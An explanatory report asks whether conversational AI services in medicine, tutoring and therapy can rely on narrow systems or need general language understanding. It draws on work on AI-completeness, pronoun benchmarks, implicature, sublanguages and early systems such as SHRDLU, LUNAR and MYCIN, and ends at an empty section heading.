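# Whether language skill can be kept narrow: AI doctors, tutors and therapists and the need for general understanding

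## The argument and the words it uses

An AI doctor, tutor or therapist is a program that does some of a professional's work through conversation, such as answering questions about symptoms, explaining fractions, or helping somebody through a bad month. In this report, a *service* means work of this kind done for a person. Some people hold that a program offering a useful service cannot be narrow, because conversing well about one subject draws on understanding of nearly every subject. If they are right, a society that wants these services has to deploy general-purpose AI, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to get most of the benefits of AI from a collection of limited tools.

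Three invented exchanges show what they have in mind.

A man with heart failure tells an AI medical assistant that he skips his water tablet on days when he is on the buses. The pharmacology is simple, since the tablet works if he takes it. But he drives a bus for a living, and the tablet will send him to the toilet several times in the next few hours, when he cannot stop. The assistant can help by asking about his shifts and whether his doctor would let him take the tablet after work.

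A girl learning negative numbers asks her tutor whether they are like goal difference. The two are quite similar. In a football league table, goal difference is goals scored minus goals let in, so a team on minus four that wins 3–0 moves up to minus one. This gives the tutor a ready-made lesson, unless it knows only the syllabus and has to steer her back to the number line.

A therapy client with anxiety mentions that her brother has made partner and that her mother has told the whole family, "so that's Christmas sorted". She means that she expects to spend Christmas hearing about him, though her words literally describe good news and a finished holiday plan. To understand her, a therapist has to know what a partner is in a law firm, how some families behave at Christmas, and that people say "sorted" about things that have gone wrong, none of which a therapy manual covers.

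In each case the words carry only part of the message. *Natural Language as an AI Problem*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a statement as a minimal specification from which an intelligent reader constructs the message using what they already know.

### The four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A useful service must converse freely.
2. Free conversation in one field draws on knowledge from any field.
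3. So a model that does it well must be general.
4. So the benefits require deploying general systems.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims of fact. The obvious challenge to step 1 is the scripted chatbot, a program that chooses among replies written in advance. If patients or pupils benefited about as much from one as from a program that talks freely, free conversation would be optional. A single helpful scripted program is enough to refute step 1 if the step is read literally. Most people who make the argument presumably mean something weaker, that a service without free conversation loses most of its value. Testing that claim requires comparing how the two kinds of program affect symptoms or exam marks.

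Step 2 would fail if real conversations in clinics and classrooms needed only a modest stock of outside knowledge, one that a patient team could list. The bus driver example proves little by itself. The step depends on how often such remarks come up, and whether they still call for new kinds of knowledge after the first few thousand. Some settings, such as weather bulletins, do have a restricted language of their own, which linguists call a sublanguage, and the language of consultations might be more restricted than it appears.

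Step 3 is an inference with a gap. "Knowledge from any field" could mean a little knowledge about everything. Someone can know that bus drivers cannot leave their buses without being able to plan a bus network or write its timetabling software. *General language understanding* is the ability to interpret and answer ordinary language on any subject, including the everyday knowledge and inference this takes. Perhaps a model could have that ability without expert skill in chemistry or programming, and perhaps in practice the two come together. The direct refutation would be a narrow model that handles the remarks about the buses, the goal difference and Christmas as well as a general model does. The remarks would have to be new to the model, since anyone can prepare a program for three sentences known in advance.

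Step 4 can fail even if the earlier steps hold. A company might need a general model to help train a smaller one, but let patients use only the smaller one. Or it might deploy the general model inside a product that lets people do very few things with it. Whether that second arrangement counts as "deploying a general system" is partly a question of wording and partly a substantive question about which kind of generality people have reason to worry about, since a system's knowledge, permitted uses and power to act can each be broad or limited.

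### What "narrow" can mean

The glossary entry *Narrow AI* on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, defines a narrow AI as one that can operate only in a relatively limited domain, such as chess or driving. It treats generality as a matter of degree and places large language models below people but fairly high on the scale, because text is a large domain. This is sensible, but a single scale is too coarse for the argument about services, because people use the word "narrow" for systems built in different ways. A few terms from machine learning help to separate them.

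*Pretraining* is the first, broad stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous and varied body of writing. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. Grammar, facts and habits of reasoning all help with prediction, so the model acquires some of each without anyone specifying them.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical questions with good answers. It adjusts the parameters that pretraining produced, so the model usually keeps most of what it had learned.

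*Distillation* means training a small model to copy the outputs of a larger one. Engineers choose which outputs to train the small model on, so they can try to pass on only one skill.

*Pruning* means removing parts of a trained network, ideally those that the intended task does not use. It can make a model narrow only if different skills occupy different parts of the network, at least to some extent.

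A *general-purpose model* is trained on very broad data and can be used for many tasks. A *narrow model* is either trained from the start only on data from one task or field, or cut down until it can do only that. A *specialised model* is a general-purpose model with further training in one field, and it keeps most of its general ability. People often call specialised models narrow, but this is a mistake when discussing step 3. A fine-tuned medical model that talks well about medicine is not evidence that narrow training is enough, because it learned most of its language in its earlier general training. A *scope-limited product* permits only certain uses, whatever the underlying model can do.

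Suppose a company sells clinics an assistant for people with diabetes. Its engineers fine-tuned a general-purpose model on diabetes consultations, then added standing instructions and a filter to turn away unrelated requests. A patient who asks for help with her tax return gets a polite refusal, so the assistant looks narrow to her. But its pretraining text was full of tax returns, along with night shifts, religious fasts and school sports days, and it relies on that breadth when she says she has started working nights and no longer knows which meal is breakfast. The product is therefore narrow in its permitted uses and general in its knowledge. If someone removed the instructions and filter, it could help with her taxes, which a truly narrow model could not do.

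People usually compare such systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In medicine, the questions often come from licensing exams or resemble them. The writer of an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter. With a real patient, the doctor has to do this, and in the bus driver's case the hard part was working out that the buses mattered.

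### "AI-complete"

The belief behind steps 2 and 3 is much older than current language models. By the 1980s, AI researchers were using the term *AI-complete* for a problem that seemed as hard as building human-level intelligence as a whole. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a family of computing problems related in such a way that a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all the others. In a 1987 dissertation, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and suggested that solving any one of these problems would solve the others.

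Language was a standard example. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, lists "The Natural Language Problem" alongside the problem of vision. According to the entry, both "may appear to be modular", but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 1991 version gives this as the position in 1991, and the 2003 version repeats the sentence with the year changed.

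Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s, gives the most compact version of the argument. People have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and research had shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Shapiro therefore concluded that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system."

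The argument depends heavily on what "complete" means. Shapiro's standard was a program that uses a language as competently as a native speaker, on anything a native speaker might discuss, and a diabetes assistant does not have to meet it. He counted vision as AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", and language use can also be defined broadly or narrowly. He also observed that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and so nobody has them for programs either, which makes step 3 hard to test.

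Two decades later Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to make the notion exact. He imagined a "Human Oracle", a function able to compute whatever any human mind can compute. A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- the Human Oracle can solve C;
- some polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time does not explode as the input grows) can convert any other problem the Oracle can solve into C.

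The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, meets both conditions almost immediately, because a judge can pose any problem as a question. Chess does not, because the starting position on a chessboard can encode only a limited amount of information.

Yampolskiy's conversion works only if the machine must solve every problem it is given. A patient can type any problem into an AI doctor's text box, as in the Turing test and unlike in chess, but the doctor can decline problems outside medicine, such as tax returns. The formal result therefore doesn't apply to AI doctors, tutors or therapists, since none of them has to accept every request. The argument depends instead on the weaker claim in step 2, that remarks from outside medicine repeatedly turn out to be medically relevant.

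Researchers who believed that language was AI-complete usually restricted the domain of their programs. A 1998 lecture slide from the University of Washington states that understanding language requires every other facet of intelligence, including planning and reasoning about physical systems. It recommends working in a limited domain, such as newspaper stories about earthquakes, or accepting only simple requests and commands, as in electronic funds transfers. Moving beyond these small domains proved difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) attributes much of this difficulty to the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the problem of coding or otherwise acquiring the myriad facts and rules that broader understanding seemed to need.

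Medicine was already a test case when Mallery (1988) reviewed expert systems in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*. These programs drew conclusions from hand-written rules, typically between 300 and 15,000 of them, and a moderately complex one took about two years to build. They worked best in small, stable parts of a field with clear boundaries. They failed whenever a task went beyond what the programmers had anticipated, and they could not detect when this happened. Medical programs had shown some promise at diagnosis, but doctors checked the results before acting, and the programs were "never left alone with the patient". Mallery argued against leaving critical decisions to expert systems in general, partly because a domain may depend on other domains that nobody has analysed, which is close to step 2.

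Mallery also noticed that, oddly, fairly simple programs could represent and use what experts know, while the common sense of ordinary people remained practically inscrutable. A program of that period might well have contained the right rule about water tablets but would have had no information about buses.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The expert systems were narrow, but they were also hand-written and unable to learn, so it is unclear which of these properties caused their failures. A narrow model that learns from a great many real consultations is different, and nobody in 1988 could try one.

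The argument in its present form, which groups the doctor, the tutor and the therapist together, has no obvious first author, but its parts had existed for decades. *Meaning, Significance and Methods of Natural Language Processing (NLP)* (2019), a set of lecture notes from the University of Rochester, contains nearly all of them. The notes call language understanding AI-complete and look forward to conversational machines that will help with education and medical care. They describe the tutoring programs of the time as mostly menu-driven, and they discuss ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns in what people typed. They do not conclude that these services need a general system.

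The same notes begin by saying that computers could not yet converse naturally about arbitrary topics, and call this the last great barrier between people and their machines. Language models can now hold such conversations. They gained this ability through pretraining on text about everything, rather than by mastering small domains one at a time and joining them up, which is a large part of why the argument now sounds so plausible. But the success of broad training shows only that breadth is enough, and leaves open whether a clinic could have managed with less.

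## Why one sentence can call on any kind of knowledge

Step 2 of the argument holds that free conversation in one field draws on knowledge from any field. The classic example comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, which imagines a computer translating a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and then finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and almost any other language has different words for the two. People who read English pick the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Grammar doesn't determine which meaning is right, and dictionaries don't list the relative sizes of things.

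Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, thought that no imaginable program could make this choice. When his colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing facts, he replied that it would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he considered a fantasy. He added that even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people constantly infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

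He was wrong about what programs could do. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) grants that too much knowledge is needed to supply it by hand, and proposes learning from large quantities of ordinary text instead. Language models have since taken that approach much further. But their success is largely consistent with his account of what a reader needs. A model pretrained on text about everything is probably the nearest thing to a universal encyclopedia that anyone has built, so someone who accepts step 2 can say that engineers solved the problem by supplying the general knowledge he said was necessary.

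### Pronouns and car washes

The computer scientist Terry Winograd found that pronouns raise the same difficulty. In his best-known example, from 1972, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is identical. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz define a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences like this. The sentences differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways, and resolving it takes world knowledge and reasoning.

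The knowledge can be about anything. One schema requires working out whether a trophy or a suitcase is too big, and another requires knowing what wolves do to a population of deer. In a third, a man with two broken ankles is on crutches, and in a month "they" should be either better or unnecessary. "They" refers to the ankles if the word is "better" and the crutches if it is "unnecessary".

Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed a collection of these schemas as a test of machine intelligence in 2011. By 2019, large pretrained models fine-tuned on similar problems were getting more than 90% right. Researchers had meanwhile built a much larger collection, WinoGrande. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) ran current models on WinoGrande's 1,767 English test items, where people score about 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, and GPT-5 with its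 extended reasoning switched off scored 83.5%. The top scores can rise little further, since the team judged 89 of the items ambiguous or wrongly marked.

In the same work, Llama 3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, small models that also learned from broad text, scored 55.5% and 51.9%, when guessing would give 50%. So broad training is not enough by itself. The translators also had to change some items because they relied on local knowledge. One English item requires knowing that cacti grow in deserts, and the Estonian version replaces this with junipers on islands. A medical assistant that serves both places needs both kinds of common sense.

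High scores on pronoun tests may also overstate the models' ability. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that language models did well on the standard tests but often failed, in ways a person would not, when the conditions changed slightly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test that is harder to pass by luck or habit. They started from a question that spread on social media in February 2026: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. A model that answers "drive" might have noticed the problem, or it might favour driving whenever somebody asks. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance,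 turns something too heavy to carry into something anyone can carry. Their score is

S = (how often the model respects the constraint when it applies) − (how often it does so when the constraint is gone).

A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The human raters scored 0.867, which is slightly inflated because the same ratings decided which items to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, and the other nine models scored lower, down to 0.410. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it also acted on constraints that weren't there 18% of the time. In a separate test of 14 models, the models scored lowest on items of the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination, averaging 61.5%. They averaged between 82% and 93% on the other types of constraint.

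These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Presumably all of them could have answered correctly if asked whether a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, but they sometimes failed to apply this fact when nobody had mentioned it. A useful service needs both the fact and the ability to recognize when it applies.

### What speakers leave out

Besides using ambiguous words, people mean things they do not say. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by saying enough, saying what they believe, staying relevant and being reasonably clear. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, the listener looks for an intended meaning that would fit it. In Grice's example, a driver says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage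 round the corner. The passer-by implies that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the answer would be pointless. Grice called this kind of implied meaning a *conversational implicature*.

Conversation in clinics depends on implicature, which is what speakers imply without saying. *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems* (McShane, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who asks a patient with stomach trouble about recent travel. The patient mentions a holiday in Mexico two weeks ago. Neither of them says that people pick up infections abroad, though that is the reason for both the question and the answer.

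According to Grice's theory, listeners look for a connection, but no list of conversational rules contains the facts they need to find it. They need to know about garages to understand the passer-by's answer, and about travel and infection to understand the patient's.

*Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) gives the most general version of this point. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought that perception relies on specialised systems, or modules, which cannot use the rest of what a person knows. In one familiar visual illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought that parsing, the first stage of understanding a sentence, is also modular and uses only the sounds and the grammar.

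Fodor thought forming beliefs was different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reconstructs his argument. He started from science, where a finding in one subject can turn out to bear on any other, so "our botany constrains our astronomy" if somebody can find the link. He called this property *isotropy*. He also thought that how plausible or simple a hypothesis is depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes. A module with access only to its own database could not draw on findings from any subject or judge a hypothesis against all of a person's beliefs, so he concluded that no module forms our beliefs.

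When we work out what somebody means by a remark, we form a belief. So if Fodor is right, a narrow system could parse sentences but not interpret them. Even parsing may draw on more knowledge than he thought. When experimenters cut the first sound from a word and leave only "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence is about an axle and "peel" if it is about an orange.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected to Fodor that a system might draw on some outside information without being able to draw on all of it. Richard Samuels pointed out that having access to a whole library does not require searching all of it each time. Both replies are compatible with Fodor's claim about relevance, but they show that it implies little about any particular conversation. Anything a nurse knows could in principle bear on what a patient says, but on a given morning a few hundred kinds of fact might cover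 nearly everything that does. The analogy with science is also strained, because the nurse has ten minutes to work out what is relevant, whereas scientists have years to find a link between botany and astronomy.

### The water pills

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019) works through what a reader must know to follow a scene in a children's book where a man slaps his pocket on hearing about a lost wallet. Among other things, the reader has to know that people can drop things without noticing and that a hand can feel a wallet through cloth. The chapter's conclusion that no AI could reliably follow such a story is out of date, but spelling out the knowledge behind a passage is still a useful method.

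Suppose a woman tells an AI medical assistant, "I take the water pills every day except Sunday, church is two hours." To understand her, a listener must work out roughly the following:

| Inference | Field it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Water pills" are diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more water. They are not tablets for purifying water. | Medicine, and patients' names for drugs |
| The second half of the sentence explains the first, though no "because" joins them. | Conversation (Grice's relevance) |
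| "Church" means a service, and "two hours" is how long it lasts rather than how far away it is. | Word meanings and religious custom |
| The service is on Sunday, probably in the morning, around when she usually takes the pill. | Religious custom and daily routine |
| The pill would send her to the toilet several times over the next few hours. | Pharmacology |
| Leaving a service again and again is embarrassing, and may mean squeezing past a row of people. | Manners, and the layout of churches |
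| She therefore skips the pill on purpose. She has not forgotten it, and does not doubt that it works. | Motives and plans |
| She takes no pill at all on Sundays, since she would probably have mentioned a late one. She misses one dose in seven. | Conversation, and arithmetic |
| Fluid may build up in her body as a result, which could be serious if she has heart failure. | Medicine |
| Two hours leaves most of the day free, so she could perhaps take the pill after church, if her prescriber agrees. | Practical reasoning and pharmacology |

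Four of the ten rows involve medicine or pharmacology. The other six come from outside the field, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the advice. For example, an assistant that missed the seventh row might offer her a phone reminder.

Each inference is also only a good guess. If her sentence ended with "church is on television", the explanation would fail, because her own toilet is down the hall. The right response would then be to ask what happens on Sundays. A model that had only learned to associate skipped water pills with toilet trouble would give the same answer to both versions. Li and colleagues built their pairs to expose this kind of mistake.

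But the table makes the case for step 2 look stronger than it is. Patients who skip a diuretic because they are going out are a familiar problem, and a medical team could prepare for them with a single rule: if someone skips the pill on certain days, ask whether they are trying to avoid needing the toilet. The rule covers church, weddings and long drives without containing any information about them. A narrow system can also ask, "What makes Sundays difficult?", although it then has to understand an answer that might be "I'm in the choir."

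### Where language is closed

The opposing theory comes from the linguist Zellig Harris, who studied the sublanguages specialists use to write about their own subject. A sublanguage is defined by closure, meaning that operations such as negating a sentence or joining it to another produce sentences that still belong to the sublanguage. Its words fall into a few classes, and only certain combinations of classes occur. In the immunology papers that Harris and his colleagues analysed at length in the 1980s, researchers inject antigens into animals and antibodies appear in tissues, but nobody writes that a tissue injected an antibody. A modest grammar of such patterns covers most of what the papers report and captures much of the meaning as well as the form.

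Bar-Hillel's problem largely goes away within a sublanguage. If "pen" always means an enclosure in livestock reports, a program can translate it correctly without knowing the size of anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computational linguistics, describing sublanguages was a central concern of machine translation in its early years. The entry's example is weather reports, which later became the field's best-known success.

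Closed subjects also helped with speech recognition. Klinger's 1975 survey, *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, reports results from Hearsay, a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University. Five speakers gave it 144 utterances on four tasks, one of them medical diagnosis, using vocabularies of between 28 and 76 words. It identified 89% of the words correctly with all its knowledge of the task, 67% without its knowledge of meanings, and 44% without its knowledge of either meanings or grammar. The subjects were small enough for programmers to supply nearly all the relevant knowledge in advance.

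Klinger also describes what happens at the edge of a domain. A program might connect garages with houses but not with cars. A user types that he likes Chevrolets, that they are economical, and that his house has a large garage. The program accepts all this. When he adds that he can get two in, it cannot interpret the sentence, although he has used only ordinary words and has not changed the subject.

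So when does a sublanguage exist? Richard Kittredge, a linguist who worked on automatic translation in Montreal, looked for a few conditions:

- the texts deal with a restricted subject;
- they serve a restricted purpose;
- they use a restricted form or channel, such as a bulletin or a log entry;
- the people who use them share specialised knowledge.

The last condition causes most of the trouble for AI doctors. Immunologists write for other immunologists, but patients have never learned the sublanguage of medicine and have no reason to stick to it.

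Parts of a medical consultation do meet the conditions. Reading back a list of medicines, checking for allergies and going through the warning signs of a stroke all have a fixed purpose and a small set of expected answers. So does the note the doctor writes afterwards, where the woman's remark might become "omits diuretic Sundays". The patient's account of what is wrong does not meet the conditions, and neither does the discussion of what she is willing to do about it. Much of a doctor's skill in conversation arguably lies in turning the patient's open language into the closed language of the note, which a narrow program could be useless at even if it could read the note.

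The exercises in a mathematics lesson use language about as narrow as it gets, and pupils make many of the same mistakes year after year. In the 1960s, a program called STUDENT could already solve algebra word problems written in restricted English by turning them into equations. Understanding a pupil takes broader knowledge when she explains her reasoning in her own words, says why she hasn't done the homework, or makes a comparison with football.

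Therapy also has closed parts, such as symptom questionnaires, worksheets and instructions for a breathing exercise. A session has a restricted purpose, but it can cover anything in the client's life. By Kittredge's conditions, it is the furthest of the three from a sublanguage. Yet it is also where a program can get by longest without understanding anything. ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, either reworded the user's sentence as a reply or, as Klinger notes, fell back on a stored remark with no content. "Tell me more about that" is a reasonable reply whether the client has mentioned a brother's promotion, a dead cat or a tax return. Clinical trials would have to determine how much such replies help.

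Bar-Hillel (1962) held that automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified translator's work, even for scientific or technological texts. In a 1960 paper, he had also worried about glossaries made for a single field. If a Russian word almost always has the same meaning in chemistry papers, a chemistry glossary will list only that meaning. When the word means something else, the translation will read smoothly but be wrong, and the person checking it may have no reason to suspect an error. A system fitted closely to a clinic's usual cases could likewise get an unusual case wrong without anyone noticing.

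### The arithmetic of rare remarks

How well sublanguages describe a clinic, compared with Fodor's open-ended beliefs, depends on how often people leave the covered field. Bar-Hillel had "no idea" how often his kind of sentence turned up, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But even if a speaker is unlikely to leave the field in any one sentence, the chance of doing so at some point grows over a conversation.

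Let *p* be the probability that any one turn by the patient calls for knowledge from outside the field that the system covers. If the turns are independent, the probability that all *n* of them stay inside is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, the share of 20-turn conversations that stay inside the field is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two in three leave it at least once. If *p* is 1%, about 82% stay inside. For 95% to stay inside, only about one turn in 390 could leave the field. These values of *p* are illustrations, and the real ones surely vary between a repeat prescription and a first therapy session.

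The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that turns are independent. Real remarks cluster, since a patient who has brought up church will probably say more about it, and some patients stick to their symptoms while others tell stories. Suppose that half of all patients never stray and the other half stray on 10% of their turns. The average is still 5%, but now 56% of conversations stay inside. In the extreme case, where all the stray turns fall in 5% of the conversations, 95% stay inside. The share could also be lower than 36%. If every patient made exactly one outside remark in 20 turns, perhaps because everyone has some reason for not following the advice, no conversation would stay inside.

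A system also need not fail when a remark falls outside its field. Many such remarks have no bearing on the advice, and the system can ask a question, decline to answer, or hand over to a person. Bar-Hillel similarly wanted a human editor to correct machine translations as long as difficult sentences sometimes occurred. He thought that accepting this removed the greatest obstacle to practical machine translation.

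Handing over to a nurse is a good way to deal with outside remarks, but it may be needed often. Suppose that *p* is 5% and the system notices nine out of ten outside remarks. About 90% of 20-turn conversations then contain no outside remark that the system misses, but about 60% contain at least one that it notices. If the system calls a nurse each time, the clinic saves little of the nurse's time. If *p* is 1%, only about 17% of conversations contain a noticed remark, which might be acceptable. Asking the patient to explain is less of a burden than calling a nurse, as long as the system can use the explanation.

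The larger concern is that a narrow system might not recognise when a remark from outside medicine is medically important. McShane suggests that an assistant in a clinic could ignore gossip and talk about pop culture by comparing what it hears with its current plans and goals, which takes little computation. This would work for most gossip, but it might also discard "church is two hours", which resembles small talk unless the listener already sees what church has to do with the pills. To see that connection, a system needs some of the outside knowledge it was supposed to do without.

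### Broad knowledge and broad ability

Suppose all of this supports step 2, *p* is high, and handing over has serious drawbacks. A good medical assistant would then need deep knowledge of medicine and some knowledge of nearly everything else, but that other knowledge could be extremely shallow. The rows of the table outside medicine require no theology or architecture, only what a twelve-year-old churchgoer could supply. Bar-Hillel's example requires knowing roughly how big a toy box is, and Winograd's requires a general idea of why councils refuse permits.

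The ability to notice which fact applies is harder to keep narrow. To work out that a woman skips a pill so that she can sit through a service, a system has to combine knowledge of medicine, manners and motives in a way nobody planned for. McShane thinks that understanding language takes reasoning well beyond language itself, including keeping track of what the other person knows, plans and wants. A system that can do this for strangers, on any topic, might well be able to do many other things.

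Yet McShane also thinks that machines can best achieve this kind of understanding when they work on specific tasks, in domains for which someone has supplied the knowledge. The language analyser used in McShane's research has a dictionary of 30,000 word senses and a catalogue of 9,000 concepts, and one prototype built with it simulated patients for training doctors. Its range is broad compared with that of a weather bulletin, but nobody would expect it to write software or design a molecule.

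Bar-Hillel, Grice and Fodor described what a listener draws on, but none asked what else the listener must be able to do. The gap in step 3 therefore remains, because a listener who needs broad knowledge may not need every ability. Some neuroscientists think the brain handles language and reasoning in largely separate networks. Whether the two can also be separated in artificial systems depends on how models learn, which people can only find out by building models.

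## Language systems built for a single subject

Around 1970, AI researchers settled on a practical way around the problem of outside knowledge. They chose subjects so small that programmers could write down everything relevant to them. If step 2 is right, such systems should run into trouble as soon as people talk to them freely. Engineers kept building them for decades, with mixed results.

### Toy blocks and moon rocks

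Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss only a table of toy blocks on a screen, and it moved the blocks with a simulated robot hand. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) starts from the idea that a program can handle language sensibly only if it has some understanding of the topic. Winograd concluded that he should pick one subject and model it thoroughly. Shapiro later argued from a similar premise that complete language skill requires complete intelligence.

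Users typed ordinary English from a vocabulary of about 200 words. As SHRDLU worked out the grammar of a sentence, it checked each phrase against its information about word meanings and blocks, and dropped any reading that made no sense. Winograd also gave it some rules about how people talk. For example, if a user asks "Is there a block on a green table?" and then "What color is it?", "it" must mean the block, because the user has just mentioned the table's colour. If the first question is "Is there a green block on a table?", "it" must mean the table.

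SHRDLU needed a great deal of machinery for a very simple world. Klinger's survey repeats the observation that it used 172 grammatical features in a setting where nobody mentioned a feeling or used a simile. The program's fame rests mostly on one published dialogue, and in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled that he had worked through it line by line. The program had some chance of answering other questions if they resembled the ones in the dialogue. Nobody tried to make SHRDLU reliable enough for a stranger to use, so it is poor evidence on either step.

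LUNAR came closer to a fair test. William Woods and his colleagues built it for NASA so that geologists could ask about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks without learning a programming language. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses, according to *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978). LUNAR used a general grammar of English to find the structure of each question, applied a set of rules to turn that structure into a small program, and ran the program on the database. For example, "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" became an instruction to find every rock coded as that type, look up its aluminium oxide concentration and take the mean.

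At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10% failed for serious reasons. The people asking were not told how to phrase their questions, but the questions had to be about the contents of the database and could not include comparatives, which LUNAR did not yet handle. The first restriction excludes the questions that matter for step 2. If a geologist had asked whether one laboratory's measurements were trustworthy, the question would have been left out of the count rather than scored as a failure. LUNAR never went into regular use, where such questions would have come up.

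Woods nevertheless describes a method that a critic of step 2 could adopt. Each time the system fails on a sentence, the programmers extend it to cover that sentence. If the subject is limited enough, they eventually reach "a virtual closure", when almost nothing new turns up. Woods thought that LUNAR had come fairly close and that SOPHIE, another single-subject system, had come closer still. He found closure harder to reach in systems less tied to one topic. He also attributed much of LUNAR's success with ambiguous sentences to its small subject, which limited what anyone could sensibly mean.

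If someone told LUNAR that all samples contain silicon, it checked the claim against its data and did not store it as a fact. Unlike a geologist querying a table, a patient spends much of a consultation telling the doctor things, and a system that cannot use what the patient says is not much help. Woods thought LUNAR could easily store facts it was told, but that drawing the right inferences from them would be hard.

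In *What Makes Evaluation Hard?*, Tennant describes testing PLANES, a system for querying records of aircraft use and maintenance. He asked people who knew the general field, but had never used PLANES, to write problems for other users to solve with it. The problems were reasonable, but most needed concepts that PLANES did not have, and the users rarely solved them. They did much better on problems that Tennant had written himself, knowing what the system covered best.

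That is a serious warning about demonstrations, including LUNAR's, but it is weaker evidence for step 2 because the problems were presumably still about aircraft. PLANES seems to have lacked knowledge of its own field, and a larger database system might have supplied that knowledge without covering buses or churches. In *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers*, Tennant (1979) separates these *conceptual* gaps from *linguistic* ones, where a program has the right concept but cannot interpret the wording. After testing two systems, he recommended extending their range of concepts.

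Even the share of questions a program answers can be misleading. The PLANES users with the highest rates of success on individual questions solved fewer of their problems than other users did. They asked for a plane's hours out of service in January, then in February, and so on, and ran out of time. A single, harder question covering every month of the year would have given them the same information.

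### Expert advice without conversation

MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, avoided most of these difficulties by not conversing freely. Its developers gave it rules drawn from infectious disease specialists. It worked backwards from a decision, such as which organism to treat, to the facts it needed, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* opens with instructions to "answer the following questions" and press the return key after each one.

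Within this format, MYCIN gave very good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each, one from MYCIN and the others from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

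MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that it was about as good as the specialists. This is still remarkable for a program with no general knowledge. It also covered every treatable infection in the ten cases, while two of the five faculty members each missed one.

But the evaluation of MYCIN began after the patients' histories had been taken. A doctor had chosen the cases from hospital records, and MYCIN received its facts from a written summary of each patient's history, examination and test results. In one case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. MYCIN could use that clue well, but somebody first had to get the patient or the family to mention the headaches and then write them down.

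MYCIN is therefore evidence against the idea that expert medical judgement requires free conversation. It is much weaker evidence against step 1, which is about services that deal directly with patients, because a doctor stood between the program and the patient. A product that keeps the doctor in that role could be narrow and useful, though it would not save the doctor much time. Yu and colleagues also left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN and whether it would improve their patients' care.

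### Weather bulletins and aircraft manuals

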